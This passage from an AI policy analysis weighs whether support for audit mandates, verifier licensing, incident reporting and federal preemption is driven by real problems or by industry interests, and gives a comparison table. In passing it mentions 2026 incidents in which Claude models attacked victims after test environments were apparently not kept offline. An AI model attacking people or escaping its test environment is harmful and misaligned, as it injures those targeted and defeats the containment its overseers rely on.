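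Agreement among many advocates is more convincing if they have separate sources of money and information. Ten bodies like the one in the first example would each call for a mandate with probability 0.95 if the problem were real and 0.80 if it weren't. If they decided independently, ten calls would raise a legislator's belief that the problem is real from 0.50 to 0.85. If nine of them just repeated the first, that belief should rise only to 0.54. Fathom's grant to Carnegie and the overlapping authorship of *Frontier AI Auditing* are reasons to count some supporters of audits as less than fully independent. The unions that told NTIA voluntary evaluations weren't enough are a better example of a separate source.

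Advocates with different funders may still draw on the same evidence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Furnas and others of the research that congressional committees and think tanks cite. Only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides of the party divide. A study of AI risk would deserve more weight if opponents of regulation relied on it as well as supporters. It would also help to know who paid for the research. Tran and colleagues mention another study, which found that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or weren't peer reviewed.

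We should also ask how well the proposed solution fits the problem. *Instrument constituencies and public policy-making* (Béland, Howlett and Mukherjee, 2017) argues that policymakers mostly match problems to solutions that already exist. We therefore shouldn't find it suspicious that evaluators had audits ready before the break-in. But a ready-made solution may fit badly, so we should start from what went wrong and list everything that could have prevented it before looking at what anyone is selling.

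For the incidents of 2026, that list would include a check that test environments were really offline, faster responses to alerts, and a duty to tell victims. An auditor or a government inspector could check the first two. Incident reporting would help with the third if the authority receiving the reports passed them on. A licensed body's opinion of a developer's safety plan might also have helped, but less directly. The list would look different for risks that haven't yet caused an incident, and evaluators may know more about those than anyone else.

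Amendments can show whose requests succeeded, if we have a dated request, the text before and after it, and some idea of who else wanted the change. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is a good example because Wiener then accepted many of its requests. But the company asked for weaker enforcement, so the letter shows influence over the bill's content, not an attempt to create demand for it. An official's mention of a request is much weaker evidence. In Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, cited by Tran and colleagues, agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Love thinks agencies often cite comments to protect themselves in court.

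A final test is whether the advocates would accept a version of the rule that paid them nothing. An insurer carried out a similar test on doctors by paying the same fee for vaginal and caesarean deliveries, which changed their relative price by 21%. *Equalizing Physician Fees had Little Effect on Cesarean Rates (1996)* compared 11,767 births from the year before and the year after the change. The caesarean rate fell by 0.7%, too little to distinguish from chance. The higher fee doesn't seem to have been the main reason for those operations, though doctors' habits may take longer than a year to change.

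The equivalent test in AI is to offer advocates of private audits a free government audit instead. Even an unpaid evaluator like METR gains access and influence from its work, so a complete test would also give those to somebody else. For developers that want preemption, the test is to offer a single national rule as strict as the strictest state's, which would end the duplication they complain about without weakening anyone's protection.

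### Comparing audits with incident reporting

Some regulatory instruments bring evaluators much more work than others, so we can compare how hard evaluators push for each. Suppose that an audit mandate would bring them $100 million a year in fees and a reporting duty only $5 million. If they cared only about revenue, they should put far more effort into the audit mandate. If they worked equally hard for both, revenue alone would not explain their effort. They might still want influence, or expect published incidents to lead to demand for audits later.

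Leadership Now Project's business leaders want compulsory reporting, and California kept a reporting duty in SB 53 after dropping the audit requirement. Evaluators' revenue can't explain much of this support for reporting. However, developers may prefer reporting because it is cheaper for them than audits. A legislature that adopts reporting without audits could therefore be responding to a real problem, to developers' wish for a lighter duty, or to both.

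Nobody seems to have counted how often evaluators call for each instrument, or how much they spend promoting it. Written comments and testimony would be fairly easy to count, but the count would miss private meetings. It should also include bodies that test models and have no position on mandates, because omitting them would make evaluators look more united than they are.

### Applying the tests

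The table shows which kind of demand the evidence favours for each proposal, and whether that evidence is strong or weak. "Undetermined" means the evidence fits both kinds about equally well or too much evidence is missing. For preemption, the problem that might be driving demand is the cost of complying with many different state laws.

| Test | Audit mandates | IVO licensing | Incident reporting | Federal preemption |
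|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Problem-driven, weak: people wanted audits before most frontier evaluators existed | Industry-made, weak: Fathom's scheme came before the bills | Problem-driven, weak: SB 1047 included it two years before the break-in | Industry-made, weak: companies sought it before Congress had a safety law to put in place of state ones |
| Support from those who lose | Problem-driven, weak: OpenAI backs federal audits, but with preemption on offer | Undetermined: California's laws cost developers little | Problem-driven, weak: Anthropic backed SB 53 but already did most of what it required | Industry-made, weak: unions and consumer advocates opposed the June draft |
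| Separate funding | Problem-driven, strong: unions and California's expert group had no audits to sell | Undetermined: most supporters of outside checks don't specify licensed private bodies | Problem-driven, strong: business leaders and legislators want it | Undetermined: some legislators may want one national rule for their own reasons |
| Fit with the problem | Problem-driven, weak: auditors could catch missed alerts, but so could inspectors | Undetermined: a government team might do the job as well | Problem-driven, strong: some victims didn't know that Claude models had attacked them | Undetermined: repeated audits waste money, but the June draft also displaced unrelated laws |
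| Amendments | Undetermined: we don't know who had audits taken out of SB 53 | Undetermined: Fathom helped with the federal bill, which then gave licensed verifiers less work | Problem-driven, weak: the federal sponsors made the duty stricter | Undetermined: we don't know who asked for the June clause |
| Versions that pay advocates nothing | Undetermined: METR charges no fee but gains access | Undetermined: we don't know whether Fathom would accept government verifiers instead | Problem-driven, strong: evaluators would earn little from it | Undetermined: we don't know whether developers would accept the strictest state's rules nationwide |
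| **Overall** | **Problem-driven, weak** | **Undetermined** | **Problem-driven, strong** | **Industry-made, weak** |
| Missing data | Lobbying records on SB 53's audits; polls that ask who should do the auditing | Fathom's donors; early drafts and correspondence with sponsors | Evaluators' and developers' positions on each reporting duty | Companies' requests to the sponsors; their position on a bill without preemption |

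We reached the overall verdicts by judgement rather than by averaging the rows above them. The tests overlap, so an average could count the same evidence twice, such as a company's letter to a legislator that bears on both timing and amendments. A single piece of conclusive evidence could also outweigh everything else in a column.

Audit mandates get a weaker verdict than incident reporting mainly because people who want outside checks often haven't said who should do them. There is strong evidence that real problems drive demand for governments to require some kind of independent check. The verdict on IVO licensing means that we can't yet separate support for licensed private verifiers from support for outside checks in general. It doesn't mean that Fathom invented the demand for licensing or that the scheme is bad.

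The conclusion about preemption is weak because a legislator could want one national rule without any encouragement from developers. The companies' lobbying shows that they wanted preemption, but it doesn't show that Congress would have left it out of the bill without the lobbying.

Some of the missing data may soon be available. OpenAI's response to Trahan's November proposal should show how far its support for audits depended on preemption, unless OpenAI objects convincingly to something else in the new text. Fathom could provide similar evidence by publishing the language it offered the sponsors, with the dates.
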